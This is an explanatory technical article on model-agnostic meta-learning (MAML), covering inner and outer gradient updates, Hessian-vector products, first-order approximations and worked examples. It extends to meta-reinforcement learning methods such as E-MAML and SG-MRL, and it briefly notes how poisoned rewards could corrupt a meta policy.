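# Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML): training a meta policy across tasks, and how manipulated training samples corrupt it

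## Learning from many tasks to learn a new one quickly

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a machine-learning model on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method. "Meta-learning" means learning to learn, and "model-agnostic" means that the method works with any model that gradient descent can train. MAML finds starting parameters from which a few steps of ordinary training on a new task should give good results. The same method can be used to fit curves, classify images and control simulated robots.

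A model of this kind is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small distance in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and a chosen step size scales each move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of data, which takes less computation but is noisier. Both methods usually start from a random point. In their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) note that a random start often needs many more iterations than a start near the optimum, or leads to a poor local minimum (a point lower than its surroundings but not low overall). MAML learns the starting point instead.

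### Tasks and samples

The simplest example in the 2017 paper is curve fitting. Each task is a sine wave with its own amplitude (between 0.1 and 5.0) and phase (between 0 and π), and a small neural network has to predict the wave's height at any input between −5 and 5 after seeing only a handful of its points. In general, a task is a source of data together with a loss that scores the model on it. The task distribution is the collection of all such tasks with their probabilities, here every sine wave in those ranges, and both the training tasks and the test tasks come from it. Learning a new task from K examples is called K-shot learning, or few-shot learning when K is small. (In classification, K counts the examples of each class.) Five points are too few to determine a curve for a learner that starts from nothing, but they are enough for one whose parameters already encode the shape of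 a sine wave, since only the amplitude and phase remain unknown.

MAML needs two sets of data for each training task. The model adapts to the task using the support samples, and is then scored on the query samples, which are fresh points from the same wave. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes these as the task's own training and validation sets. They are kept separate because a network can pass exactly through five support points and still be wrong everywhere else.

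Training therefore runs on two levels. An inner update adapts the starting parameters, called the initialisation and written θ, to one task using its support samples. An outer update then changes θ according to how well the adapted versions did on the query samples of a batch of tasks. Tasks take the place of the single examples used in ordinary training, and the developer holds some back for the final test.

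### Tasks in which the model acts

The second example is a control problem. A point on a plane has to reach a goal, and the goal's position, somewhere in a unit square, changes from task to task. The model observes only the point's position, so it can learn where the goal is only through the reward, a number it receives after each move. Here the reward is minus the squared distance to the goal.

This kind of learning is called reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule that turns the current state (the point's position) into probabilities over possible actions (velocities of at most 0.1 along each axis). An episode ends when the point comes within 0.01 of the goal or after 100 steps, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*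 (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses a very similar example, with goals on a circle around the starting position. After meta-training, the agent adapts to a new goal in a handful of episodes, while a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions with the environment.

The learner cannot differentiate the return directly, because it has no model of how the environment responds. Policy-gradient methods instead run the policy, record trajectories and use them to estimate how to change the parameters. REINFORCE, one of the earliest such methods, makes actions that lead to high returns more probable and actions that lead to low returns less probable, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. When MAML trains a policy, the initialisation is itself a policy, called the meta policy. The support samples are trajectories that the meta policy produces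 on a task, and the query samples are new trajectories from the adapted policy.

All of this assumes that the samples have not been tampered with. Poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that the model learns something wrong. In the curve-fitting example, an attacker might shift the heights of some of the points. In the control example, changing only the recorded rewards could be enough. In the basic REINFORCE estimate, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same episode return weights every action in the trajectory, so one false reward alters the credit for the entire episode. The damage may also spread beyond the task where it happened, because every later task starts from the same initialisation.

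### Good after adaptation, whatever it is before

MAML looks for a starting point that performs well after adaptation. The starting point need not perform well before adaptation, and often it does not. On the moving-point problem, the meta policy's average return was about −40 before adapting and about −12 after a single update.

Finn and colleagues point out that training one model on all the tasks at once, then fine-tuning it on a new one, works poorly in their examples because different tasks require different outputs for the same input. A network that can't tell the tasks apart tends towards the average output. For sine waves with evenly spread amplitudes and phases, that average is a wave with an amplitude of about 1.6, which is the right answer to almost none of the tasks. For the moving point, it is a policy that heads for the middle of the square wherever the goal is. Finn and colleagues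 also trained 500 separate networks on 500 waves and averaged their parameters, but the resulting network adapted even less well than the one trained on all the tasks.

Averaging can also mislead when some tasks are faster to learn than others. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) analyses a case with one easy task and one hard one. A version with a single parameter w is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the hard task has the loss 0.1w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the easy task has the loss 0.5(w − 6)², which is five times as steep and lowest at w = 6. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 5, close to the easy task's solution.

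Now the learner may take one step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on whichever task it is given. On the easy task this step lands exactly on 6 from any starting point, so the start can be chosen to suit the hard task, and the best choice is w = 0. Before adaptation, w = 0 is much worse than w = 5, with an average loss of 9 against 1.5. After one step, the average loss from w = 0 is zero, while from w = 5 it is still 0.8, because a single step on the hard task's shallow bowl covers only a fifth of the distance to the minimum.

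Collins and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. Training on the average loss settles near the solutions of the easy tasks, meaning those on which gradient descent converges quickly, and MAML settles nearer to the hard ones. How much MAML gains depends on the collection of tasks. The hard tasks must be a good deal harder than the easy ones (though not impossibly hard), and their solutions must lie close together and far from those of the easy tasks. With enough adaptation data, the error left over after adaptation is larger for average-loss training by a factor of roughly

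1 + R²/r_H,

where R is the distance between the centres of the two groups of solutions, scaled for the number of dimensions, and r_H is the spread of the hard group. In one favourable environment the factor was about 3. If the hard tasks' solutions scatter widely, no single starting point is near them all and most of the advantage goes.

In principle, MAML should do at least as well as average-loss training, because its training objective matches the way the model will be used, but the improvement may be too small to justify the extra computation. Collins and colleagues cite several papers on few-shot image classification in which training without any inner update did about as well. In reinforcement learning, Beck and colleagues describe the trade-off as better sample efficiency on new tasks in exchange for much more data during training and some loss of generality, since the learned procedure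 fits the tasks it was trained on. They also distinguish uses in which the agent can first explore freely, and only the final policy counts, from uses in which every step counts from the start. A starting policy with poor returns is harmless in the first case but much less acceptable in the second, such as when a robot is already moving around a kitchen.

Meta-learning is easily confused with multi-task learning and transfer learning. Multi-task learning trains a model to solve a fixed set of known tasks and doesn't aim to prepare it for unseen ones. Transfer learning applies knowledge from ordinary training to a new task. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish meta-learning by its explicit outer objective, which measures how useful the prior knowledge is for learning something new.

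### Origins, alternatives and present use

Hospedales and colleagues trace meta-learning to 1987, thirty years before MAML, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed neural networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. Yoshua Bengio and others then tried to learn the rule by which a network updates its connections. Proposals to train such systems by gradient descent appeared in 1991 and were extended in 2001, and the first use in reinforcement learning dates from 1995. Sebastian Thrun later gave a working definition of "learning to learn", which is that a learner's performance on tasks from a family improves with the number of tasks it has seen. Unlike much of this work, the MAML method of Finn and colleagues doesn't learn an update rule. It adapts the model by plain gradient descent, adds no parameters, and learns only the initial parameter values.

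Two other families of methods were the main alternatives to MAML in 2017 and still are. Recurrent learners such as RL² keep their weights fixed on a new task and adapt through an internal memory of what has happened so far. Comparison-based classifiers, such as Siamese networks and matching networks, learn a measure of similarity and label a new example according to the labelled examples it most resembles. They do well on images but are hard to extend to control.

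In their survey, Hoppmann and Scholz call MAML the foundational gradient-based algorithm, but they report that the strongest meta-reinforcement learners are now memory-based and use the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Their example of the state of the art is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. On a benchmark in which a simulated cheetah must run at a given speed, they report an average return of about −150 for MAML and about −25 for several memory-based methods. On tasks from outside the training distribution, the figures were about −500 for MAML and −100 for the better memory-based methods. On some robot-manipulation tasks, however, MAML came close to a 100% success rate, while a rival method's performance fluctuated. The drawback of MAML that Hoppmann and Scholz stress most is its weakness outside the training distribution.

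MAML is also hard to scale to large networks. The networks in the original experiments were only about four layers deep, and *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) lists difficulty scaling to deeper ones among MAML's limitations. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) identifies the method's computing and memory demands as its downside for large language models. Large pretrained models also show some of the same quick adaptation without explicit meta-training, which raises the question of whether it is needed.

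MAML nonetheless remains in wide use. Hoppmann and Scholz plausibly attribute this to the many practical problems that cover a narrow range of tasks, with little data for each and sometimes only a small device to run on. Such problems don't need a generalist agent. Their survey's examples include medical prediction, biomass energy production and the diagnosis of faults in bearings. Researchers are also still building on MAML for language models. *Adaptive Constraint Propagation* (2026) uses it to train a single policy for structured inference, where a model's output must follow a grammar or other constraints. The tasks are different languages, grammars and types of constraint, and the policy adapts to a new one in five to ten gradient steps.

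## Computing the inner and outer updates

MAML's inner update is ordinary gradient descent. The outer update requires more computation because its gradient must include how the adapted parameters change with θ, which affects the final loss only through them.

### One cycle of training

For supervised learning, Finn and colleagues start from a random θ and repeat the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
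2. For each task, draw K support samples and compute ∇L(θ), the gradient of their loss at θ. (A gradient lists the slope of the loss along every parameter.)
3. Take the inner update θ' = θ − α∇L(θ), which gives each task its own adapted parameters θ'.
4. For each task, draw query samples and compute their loss at θ'.
5. Add up the query losses of the whole batch, find the gradient of that sum with respect to θ (not θ'), and move θ against it by a step of size β.

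In the sine-wave experiment, the network had two hidden layers of 40 units, with 1,761 parameters in total. Each inner update was a single step on ten points of one wave, with α = 0.01 and squared error as the loss. For the outer update, Finn and colleagues replaced the plain step with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. If the batch holds four waves, each cycle computes four versions of θ' from the same θ, then discards them and keeps only the updated θ for the next cycle. After training, a user with a new task needs only steps 2 and 3.

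A programmer can easily forget to draw fresh samples in step 4. The documentation page *Higher-order derivatives* for the Python library JAX shows the MAML gradient with a short code example that passes the same data to both updates. This is enough to demonstrate the differentiation, but in real training it would favour starting points that merely fit the samples used in the inner update.

### Differentiating through the inner update

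Take a model with a single parameter and move θ by a tiny amount. The adapted value θ' = θ − αL'(θ) moves too, but by a different amount, because the slope L' at the new starting point is different. The ratio of the two movements is

dθ'/dθ = 1 − αL''(θ),

where L'' is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. By the chain rule, the derivative of the query loss with respect to θ is this ratio times the slope of the query loss at θ':

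(1 − αL''(θ)) × L'(θ').

The bracket is the fraction of a shift in θ that remains after the inner update. Where the loss is linear, the curvature is zero and the whole shift remains. Where the loss curves sharply upward around a minimum, starting further from the minimum gives a larger gradient and so a larger step back toward it, which cancels most of the shift.

With many parameters, the Hessian H takes the place of L''. It is a square matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes when parameter j moves. The meta-gradient for one task is then

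(I − αH)∇L(θ'),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The outer update adds these vectors up over the batch. (Some papers average them, which only rescales β.)

In *Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Ji, Yang and Liang (2020) compute H from the support samples at θ and ∇L(θ') from the query samples at θ' for tasks with fixed data sets. The support samples therefore affect the outer update both through θ' and through H. In *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019) draw a separate batch for the Hessian, which can be smaller than the other batches to save computation.

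The Hessian itself would be a burden. For the sine-wave network it has about 3.1 million entries, and for a network with a million parameters it would have a trillion. MAML doesn't need the matrix, however. Writing v for ∇L(θ'), the meta-gradient is v − αHv, and the only new quantity in it is the vector Hv, the Hessian-vector product. The following identity gives Hv without H:

Hv = ∇(∇L(θ) · v), with v held constant.

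The dot product multiplies the gradient and the vector v entry by entry and adds the results, giving a single number, which is the kind of output machine-learning libraries differentiate best. For example, the loss L = a²b has gradient (2ab, a²), and its Hessian at a = 1, b = 2 has rows (4, 2) and (2, 0). For v = (1, 3), multiplying the Hessian by v gives Hv = (10, 2). The shortcut differentiates the dot product 2ab + 3a² instead, which gives (2b + 6a, 2a) = (10, 2) without forming a matrix.

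Pearlmutter published this technique in 1994, and in theory it takes about as much computation as a few gradients. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts supports this for JAX, where a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient on one image-recognition network and two transformers. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long on the transformers, though the test used an early version of the relevant functions and could not compile them.

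Fallah and colleagues offer a way to avoid second derivatives altogether. Their Hessian-free MAML computes the ordinary gradient at two points on either side of θ, a short distance δ along v, and takes the difference:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + δv) − ∇L(θ − δv)) / 2δ.

This is exact when the loss is quadratic. Otherwise the error shrinks with δ, and it is small when the curvature changes slowly.

### Several inner steps

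Often one inner step is not enough. Suppose the model takes three, from θ to θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, all on the support samples. Each step passes on only part of a shift in its starting point, so the chain rule contributes one bracket for each:

(I − αH₀)(I − αH₁)(I − αH₂)∇L(θ₃).

H₀, H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians at θ, θ₁ and θ₂. Ji and colleagues give the general form, in which N steps produce N brackets. The calculation runs from right to left, starting with the query gradient at θ₃. It multiplies this gradient by the last bracket, using one Hessian-vector product, and works back to θ.

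To work backwards through the inner updates, the program has to keep θ, θ₁ and θ₂, and either keep or recompute the network's intermediate results at each of them. A straightforward implementation therefore needs memory in proportion to the number of steps, which is a large part of why MAML has been hard to scale. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) found that some of this memory use is avoidable. All the open-source implementations they checked use reverse-mode differentiation at both the inner and outer levels. Reverse mode runs a calculation forwards, stores its intermediate values and then works back through them. Forward mode computes the derivative alongside the calculation, so it doesn't need to store those values. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the program can compute products with it in forward mode and get the same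 meta-gradient.

Kemaev and colleagues tested the change on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters, using two, four or eight inner steps, on MAML and two related problems. It cut working memory by about 75% in 80% of the set-ups, and by more than 90% in the best cases. The memory figures exclude the stored parameters, which still take up more memory with every inner step. The median time saving was 12%. The change removes an obstacle to using MAML on large language models, but the experiments measured only memory and speed, so they don't show that the resulting models adapt well.

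### First-order MAML

First-order MAML reduces computation by leaving out H. It replaces the factor I − αH with I, so the meta-gradient is ∇L(θ'). With several inner steps, it drops every such factor and uses the query gradient at the last point. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) describes this as treating the inner gradients as constants, so the program only has to compute θ', compute an ordinary gradient there, and apply that gradient to θ.

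First-order MAML still differs from plain training on the summed loss because it takes each task's gradient at the adapted parameters instead of at θ. This difference is enough for good results on some problems. Finn and colleagues tested both versions of MAML on MiniImagenet, a benchmark of small photographs. Given one example of each of five new classes, first-order MAML classified 48.1% of new images correctly and exact MAML 48.7%, a gap well within the margin of error. With five examples of each class, both reached about 63%. Leaving out the second derivatives made the network computation roughly a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that the loss may have had little curvature, since networks built from rectified linear units (which output either zero or their input) are close to linear over short distances.

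Nichol and colleagues give another explanation, which doesn't depend on the curvature being negligible. They expand the average meta-gradient for small α and find two main terms. One is the gradient of the average loss, as in plain training. The other moves θ towards places where gradients from different samples of the same task point in similar directions, so that a step on some samples helps with the others. In their account, this second term produces quick learning, and first-order MAML keeps it at half the strength it has in exact MAML.

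The effect of the weakening depends on the tasks. Fallah and colleagues compared the methods on a small matrix-factorisation problem. First-order and exact MAML did about equally well when the tasks were similar and the gradients noisy, but first-order MAML settled at a worse point when the tasks were less similar.

### Two tasks worked by hand

An example with one parameter and two equally likely tasks shows how large the gap can be. The shallow task has loss ½θ², with its minimum at θ = 0 and curvature 1. The steep task has loss ½·9(θ − 10)², with its minimum at θ = 10 and curvature 9. The inner step size is α = 0.1, and each task's support and query losses are the same, as if the task had unlimited data.

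Plain training on the sum of the losses stops where the two slopes cancel:

θ + 9(θ − 10) = 0, so θ = 9.

For MAML, the inner update comes first. On the shallow task it gives θ' = θ − 0.1θ = 0.9θ, which leaves 90% of the distance to the solution. On the steep task it gives θ' = θ − 0.9(θ − 10), which leaves only 10%. The query gradients at these adapted points are 0.9θ and 9 × 0.1(θ − 10) = 0.9(θ − 10). First-order MAML adds them up as they are and stops where

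0.9θ + 0.9(θ − 10) = 0, so θ = 5.

Exact MAML first multiplies each gradient by its bracket, which is 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 for the shallow task and 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.1 for the steep one. It stops where

0.81θ + 0.09(θ − 10) = 0, so θ = 1.

| Method | Initialisation θ | Summed loss before adapting | Shallow task after one step | Steep task after one step | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
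| Plain training | 9 | 45 | 32.805 | 0.045 | 32.85 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 125 | 10.125 | 1.125 | 11.25 |
| Exact MAML | 1 | 365 | 0.405 | 3.645 | 4.05 |

Before adaptation, exact MAML's start is by far the worst of the three, with a loss about eight times that of plain training. After one inner step, its loss is about an eighth of plain training's. As in the earlier example with w, the best start lies near the shallow task's solution, because one step covers only a tenth of the distance on that task but nine tenths on the steep one.

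One outer update from θ = 5 shows where the methods part. The inner updates lead to 4.5 on the shallow task and 9.5 on the steep one, where the query gradients are 4.5 and −4.5. Their sum is 0, so first-order MAML stays where it is. Exact MAML computes

0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × (−4.5) = 4.05 − 0.45 = 3.6.

With an outer step size of β = 0.5, θ moves from 5 to 3.2, and the summed loss after adaptation falls from 11.25 to about 6.23. Each further update removes 45% of the remaining distance to θ = 1.

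The two query gradients are equally strong at θ = 5, but θ affects the adapted value much more on the shallow task than on the steep one. If θ moves down by 1, the adapted value moves down by 0.9 on the shallow task, which clearly helps, and by only 0.1 on the steep task, which does little harm. First-order MAML ignores this difference and treats both changes as 1.

The example can also be used to test code. At θ = 5, the gradient of the plain summed loss is −40, the first-order meta-gradient is 0, and the exact meta-gradient is 3.6. If code meant to compute the exact meta-gradient returns 0, it has dropped the second derivatives, perhaps because it treated the inner gradient as a constant.

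A second inner step strengthens the effect. After two steps, 81% of the original distance to the solution remains on the shallow task and 1% on the steep task. Exact MAML then settles at about θ = 0.014, very close to the shallow task's solution, while first-order MAML settles at θ = 1.

### Why slow tasks pull the initialisation towards them

Fallah and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms. They argue that MAML ends up nearer to the solutions of tasks that are both probable and hard for gradient descent. In their example with three equally likely tasks and two steps of gradient descent, the starting point makes a substantial difference only on the hardest task.

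For quadratic losses this argument becomes a formula. In one dimension, each method settles at a weighted average of the tasks' solutions, and the weights depend on the curvature ρ of each task. The closed forms that Fallah and colleagues derive reduce to the following weights:

- plain training: ρ, which is 1 for the shallow task and 9 for the steep one
- first-order MAML: ρ(1 − αρ), which is 0.9 for both
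- exact MAML: ρ(1 − αρ)², which is 0.81 for the shallow task and 0.09 for the steep one

One factor of (1 − αρ) appears because the inner step shortens the distance to the solution, which makes the query gradient smaller. Exact MAML has a second factor because the inner step also multiplies any shift in θ by (1 − αρ). If αρ = 1, a single step solves the task, and the task's weight is zero. This happened to the easy task in the earlier example with w, where the best start was the hard task's solution.

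Fallah and colleagues give the condition number, the ratio between a loss's largest and smallest curvature, as one example of how to measure a task's hardness. A high ratio slows gradient descent. But a loss with one parameter has only one curvature, so its condition number is always 1, for the shallow task and the steep one alike. Collins and colleagues instead use the speed of convergence, which does differ between the two tasks because all the tasks share one step size. Hardness in this sense depends on both the task and the step size. If each task had its own ideal step size, one step would solve either task from any start, and neither would affect θ.

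A task with almost no curvature is very slow to learn, but it gets little weight because errors on it add almost nothing to the loss. If the shallow task's curvature were 0.01 instead of 1, exact MAML would settle at about θ = 9, close to the steep task's solution. For a given α, the weight is greatest at ρ = 1/(3α), which is about 3.3 here. This is why the hard tasks in Collins and colleagues' result must not be impossibly hard. A rare task also has less influence, because each task's weight is multiplied by its probability. If only one task in ten were the shallow one, exact MAML would settle at θ = 5.

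In few-shot learning, the inner step has only a handful of samples to work from. Collins and colleagues show that this gives each task extra weight, which grows with the cube of the curvature. Suppose the two tasks are linear regressions with one normally distributed input, whose variance is 1 in the shallow task and 9 in the steep one. Their formula then adds 2α²ρ³/m to each task's weight, where m is the number of support samples. Exact MAML settles at θ = 1 with unlimited samples, as before, but at about 2.3 with 100 samples and about 6.6 with ten. A few samples give a poor estimate of the slope, so a step on the steep task can badly overshoot or fall short, and the error is larger the further the model starts from that task's solution. One step no longer reliably solves the steep task, so it becomes worthwhile to start nearer to its solution.

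Neural networks don't have quadratic losses, so it is less clear how far these results apply to them. Collins and colleagues prove a related result for two-layer networks with two tasks and exact inner gradients. If MAML settles close enough to both tasks' solutions, and the tasks differ enough in curvature, the slope there is smaller on the hard task than on the easy one, up to a small error. Plain training settles where the two slopes are equal in size. The two-task example follows the same pattern. Both slopes have size 9 at θ = 9, where plain training settles. At θ = 1, where MAML settles, they are 1 on the shallow task and 81 on the steep one.

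Further experiments used photographs from CIFAR-100. The easy tasks had two classes with ten examples each, and the hard tasks had 20 classes with one example each, so guessing would score 5%. When half of the training tasks were hard, MAML classified 17.9% of images correctly on hard tasks with unseen classes, against 8.6% for training without an inner update. When only one training task in a hundred was hard, the figures were 11.8% and 8.2%. The weights would predict such a drop for rare tasks, although the number of classes and examples is only a stand-in for how slowly gradient descent converges. But MAML also did better on the easy tasks, by about eight percentage points in both cases, whereas in the example with two tasks, exact MAML does worse than plain training on the steep task and better only on the shallow one. The influence of slow tasks therefore can't be the only reason MAML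 helps deep networks.

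## Sampling trajectories to train a meta policy

In supervised MAML, the data are fixed before training starts, whereas a meta policy produces its own data by acting. Training a meta policy therefore takes more resources. The formula for the meta-gradient also changes, because θ now affects which samples the inner update uses.

### One cycle with trajectories

Finn and colleagues keep the five steps of the supervised cycle and replace the data points with trajectories. On each task in the batch, the meta policy produces the support trajectories for the inner update. After that update, the adapted policy produces the query trajectories for the outer update. Both updates add the gradient instead of subtracting it, because the goal is to increase the return. If J(θ) is the expected return of policy θ on one task, the inner update is θ' = θ + α∇J(θ).

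The estimate of ∇J(θ) averages the following quantity over the support trajectories:

g(τ; θ) = Σₕ ∇log π(aₕ|sₕ; θ) Rₕ

Here τ is a trajectory, π(aₕ|sₕ; θ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₕ in state sₕ, and Rₕ is the discounted reward from step h to the end of the episode. Unlike the basic REINFORCE estimate, this one leaves out the rewards earned before each action. This reduces the noise without changing the average, since an action can't affect earlier rewards.

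Developers can use different methods for the inner and outer updates. For instance, *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses REINFORCE for the inner update and trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the outer one. TRPO limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Each cycle uses a lot of data. On a version of the moving-point problem, *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Fallah, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2020) drew 20 tasks per cycle and ran 20 episodes of up to 100 moves for each inner update. This adds up to 400 support trajectories per cycle and 200,000 over the 500 training cycles, not counting query trajectories. The way tasks are drawn also affects how well the policy adapts. In a similar navigation problem, *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025)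 compared three ways of drawing them, and a uniform draw consistently gave better adaptation than a partial or biased one.

### New trajectories for every inner step

A policy gradient is an average over the trajectories that the current policy would produce. Suppose the meta policy starts by moving left half of the time, and the adapted policy does so one time in ten. About half of the trajectories sampled from the meta policy start with a move left, so a gradient computed from them at θ' would give such trajectories five times their proper weight. Ten points on a sine wave, however, remain a fair sample whatever the network's parameters are.

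Three inner steps can share one support set in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning they require three support batches, sampled with θ, θ₁ and θ₂, followed by a query batch sampled with θ₃. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) points out that the number of samples and the time to compute the gradient both grow linearly with the number of inner updates.

Old trajectories can in principle be reused with importance weights, which divide each trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Each weight is the product of the probability ratios for the individual actions. If each of 100 actions is only 5% more probable under the new policy, the weight is about 131, and a few such trajectories can dominate the average. For this reason, Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *MAME*, rejected plain importance weighting when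 the two policies differ widely.

### The meta policy collects the data it adapts on

A good meta policy must have parameters close to those of good policies for many tasks, and it must also produce trajectories that contain the information the inner update needs. The second requirement is easy to meet in the moving-point problem, where the rewards from almost any movement show which direction is better.

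Gurumurthy and colleagues describe a harder case, with goals along a semicircle and a reward only near the goal. If the meta policy stays near the centre, every support trajectory receives zero reward. The estimated gradient is also zero, so θ' equals θ and the policy learns nothing about the task. One or two gradient steps may not be enough to turn the best policy for collecting data, which sweeps around the semicircle, into the best adapted policy, which goes straight to the goal.

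The support trajectories also influence the query trajectories, because they determine θ', and θ' determines which states the agent visits next. Altering the support rewards, as in the attacks covered in a later section, would therefore change the query batch even if nobody modified that batch directly.

### An exact step or an estimated one

Two different objectives both go by the name of MAML in reinforcement learning. The exact-step objective is the average over tasks of

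J(θ + α∇J(θ)),

where ∇J(θ) is the true gradient. The sampled-step objective is the average over tasks and over support batches D of

J(θ + αĝ(θ, D)),

where ĝ(θ, D) is the gradient estimated from the trajectories in D. Finn and colleagues wrote down the exact-step objective. In practice, as Fallah and colleagues point out, an agent almost never has the exact gradient, which would require averaging over every possible trajectory.

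A problem with a single decision shows the difference. The agent chooses between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0. It chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the expected return is p. Let θ = 0, so that p = ½, and let α = 4, a large step that makes the effects easy to see.

- With the exact gradient, p(1 − p) = ¼, the inner update leads to θ' = 1 and an expected return of 0.731.
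- With a single support trajectory, the agent tries A half of the time. The estimated gradient is then 1 − p = ½, which leads to θ' = 2 and a return of 0.881. The other half of the time it tries B, earns nothing, stays at θ' = 0 and has a return of 0.5. The average is 0.690.

The estimated gradient is correct on average, but the average return after adaptation is lower than with the exact step. This is because the return flattens out as θ grows, so a step that is too long adds less return than a step that is too short loses. With 20 support trajectories, the average return would be about 0.729, close to the exact-step value.

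*ProMP* (Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues, 2018) treats the two formulations as having the same objective, while Fallah and colleagues treat them as different problems. The example supports Fallah and colleagues for any finite batch, though the difference is small when the batch is large.

### The extra term in the meta-gradient

For one task, the sampled-step objective is a sum over every support batch that could occur:

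V(θ) = Σ_D q(D; θ) J(θ'),  with θ' = θ + αĝ(θ, D).

Here q(D; θ) is the probability of drawing the batch D. The parameters θ enter this expression twice, through the adapted parameters θ' and through the probability of the batch. The product rule gives one term for each:

∇V = Σ_D q(D; θ) (I + αM)∇J(θ') + Σ_D ∇q(D; θ) J(θ').

M is the matrix of derivatives of ĝ with the batch held fixed. To turn the second sum into an average that sampling can estimate, write ∇q as q∇log q. The log-probability of a batch is the sum of the log-probabilities of its trajectories. Each of those contains the probability of the starting state, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the rest disappears from the gradient:

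∇V = E_D [ (I + αM)∇J(θ') + J(θ') Σ_{τ∈D} ∇log π(τ; θ) ].

The adaptation term, the part with the bracket, corresponds to the supervised meta-gradient. The sampling term is the return after adaptation times the gradient of the log-probability of the support trajectories. It has no supervised counterpart because θ doesn't affect which examples a data set contains.

The sampling term makes support trajectories more probable if they lead to a high return after adaptation. Their own rewards affect this term only through the inner update, so a trajectory that moves away from the goal and earns little reward can still become more probable if the update it produces leads to a high return. Rothfuss and colleagues describe this as ordinary reinforcement learning on the meta policy, with the return after adaptation as the reward and the inner update as part of the unknown environment.

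In the one-decision problem, the gradient of the log-probability is ½ for A and −½ for B. The sampling term is 0.881 × ½ = 0.440 when the agent tries A and 0.5 × (−½) = −0.25 when it tries B, so its average is 0.095. The adaptation term is 0 after A, where the bracket is zero, and ¼ after B, so its average is 0.125. The full meta-gradient is the sum of these averages, 0.220. A program that leaves out the sampling term gets 0.125, which is 43% too small.

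The sampling term is also noisy, since its values of 0.440 and −0.25 are both far from their average of 0.095. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from J(θ') reduces the noise without changing the average, because ∇log π averages zero. With a baseline of 0.690, the term is 0.095 after either action. The noise is harder to remove in real problems. With 20 trajectories of 100 moves, for example, the return after adaptation is a single number used to assign credit to 2,000 actions at once.

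Fallah and colleagues print the formula with an unbiased estimate of the full Hessian of J in place of M. This counts twice the effect of θ on which trajectories occur, once in the Hessian and once in the sampling term. In the example, it gives a meta-gradient of 0.273 instead of 0.220. An implementation can get the correct matrix by differentiating the sampled inner update with the batch held fixed.

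### E-MAML and SG-MRL

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) introduced the sampling term in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They derived it by treating the support trajectories as random draws from the meta policy. The resulting algorithm is E-MAML, where the E stands for exploration. They expected the term to encourage the meta policy to gather information regardless of its immediate rewards, but they described this interpretation as an open question.

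One test of E-MAML used Krazy World, a grid in which the effects of the coloured tiles change from task to task. Some tiles give a reward, some kill the agent, and some open only with a key. E-MAML learned faster than MAML, although the two reached comparable final performance. In a set of mazes, E-MAML also did better than MAML, but the memory-based learner RL² beat both.

Stochastic Gradient Meta-Reinforcement Learning (SG-MRL), the algorithm of Fallah and colleagues, addresses the same sampled-step objective. It follows MAML's cycle but adds the sampling term to the outer update. In that term, it estimates J(θ') as the average return of the query trajectories. It needs no extra trajectories, and in their tests it took at most 5% longer than MAML.

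SG-MRL sums the log-probability gradients of all the support trajectories, whereas the E-MAML formula averages over pairs of one support and one query trajectory. The sum is correct when a whole batch produces a single inner update. Averaging over 20 support trajectories would make the term 20 times too small.

#### The convergence guarantee

The theorem for SG-MRL covers a finite set of tasks with episodes of fixed length and makes three assumptions:

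- Rewards lie between 0 and some constant R.
- The gradient of log π has length at most G, and its matrix of second derivatives has norm at most L.
- Those second derivatives change at a bounded rate as θ changes.

Policies that choose actions by a softmax over bounded features satisfy the conditions on π. A neural network satisfies them only under further restrictions, such as bounded weights and smooth activations. The requirement that rewards be at least zero matters less, since the argument holds for any bounded return, and the navigation test used negative rewards.

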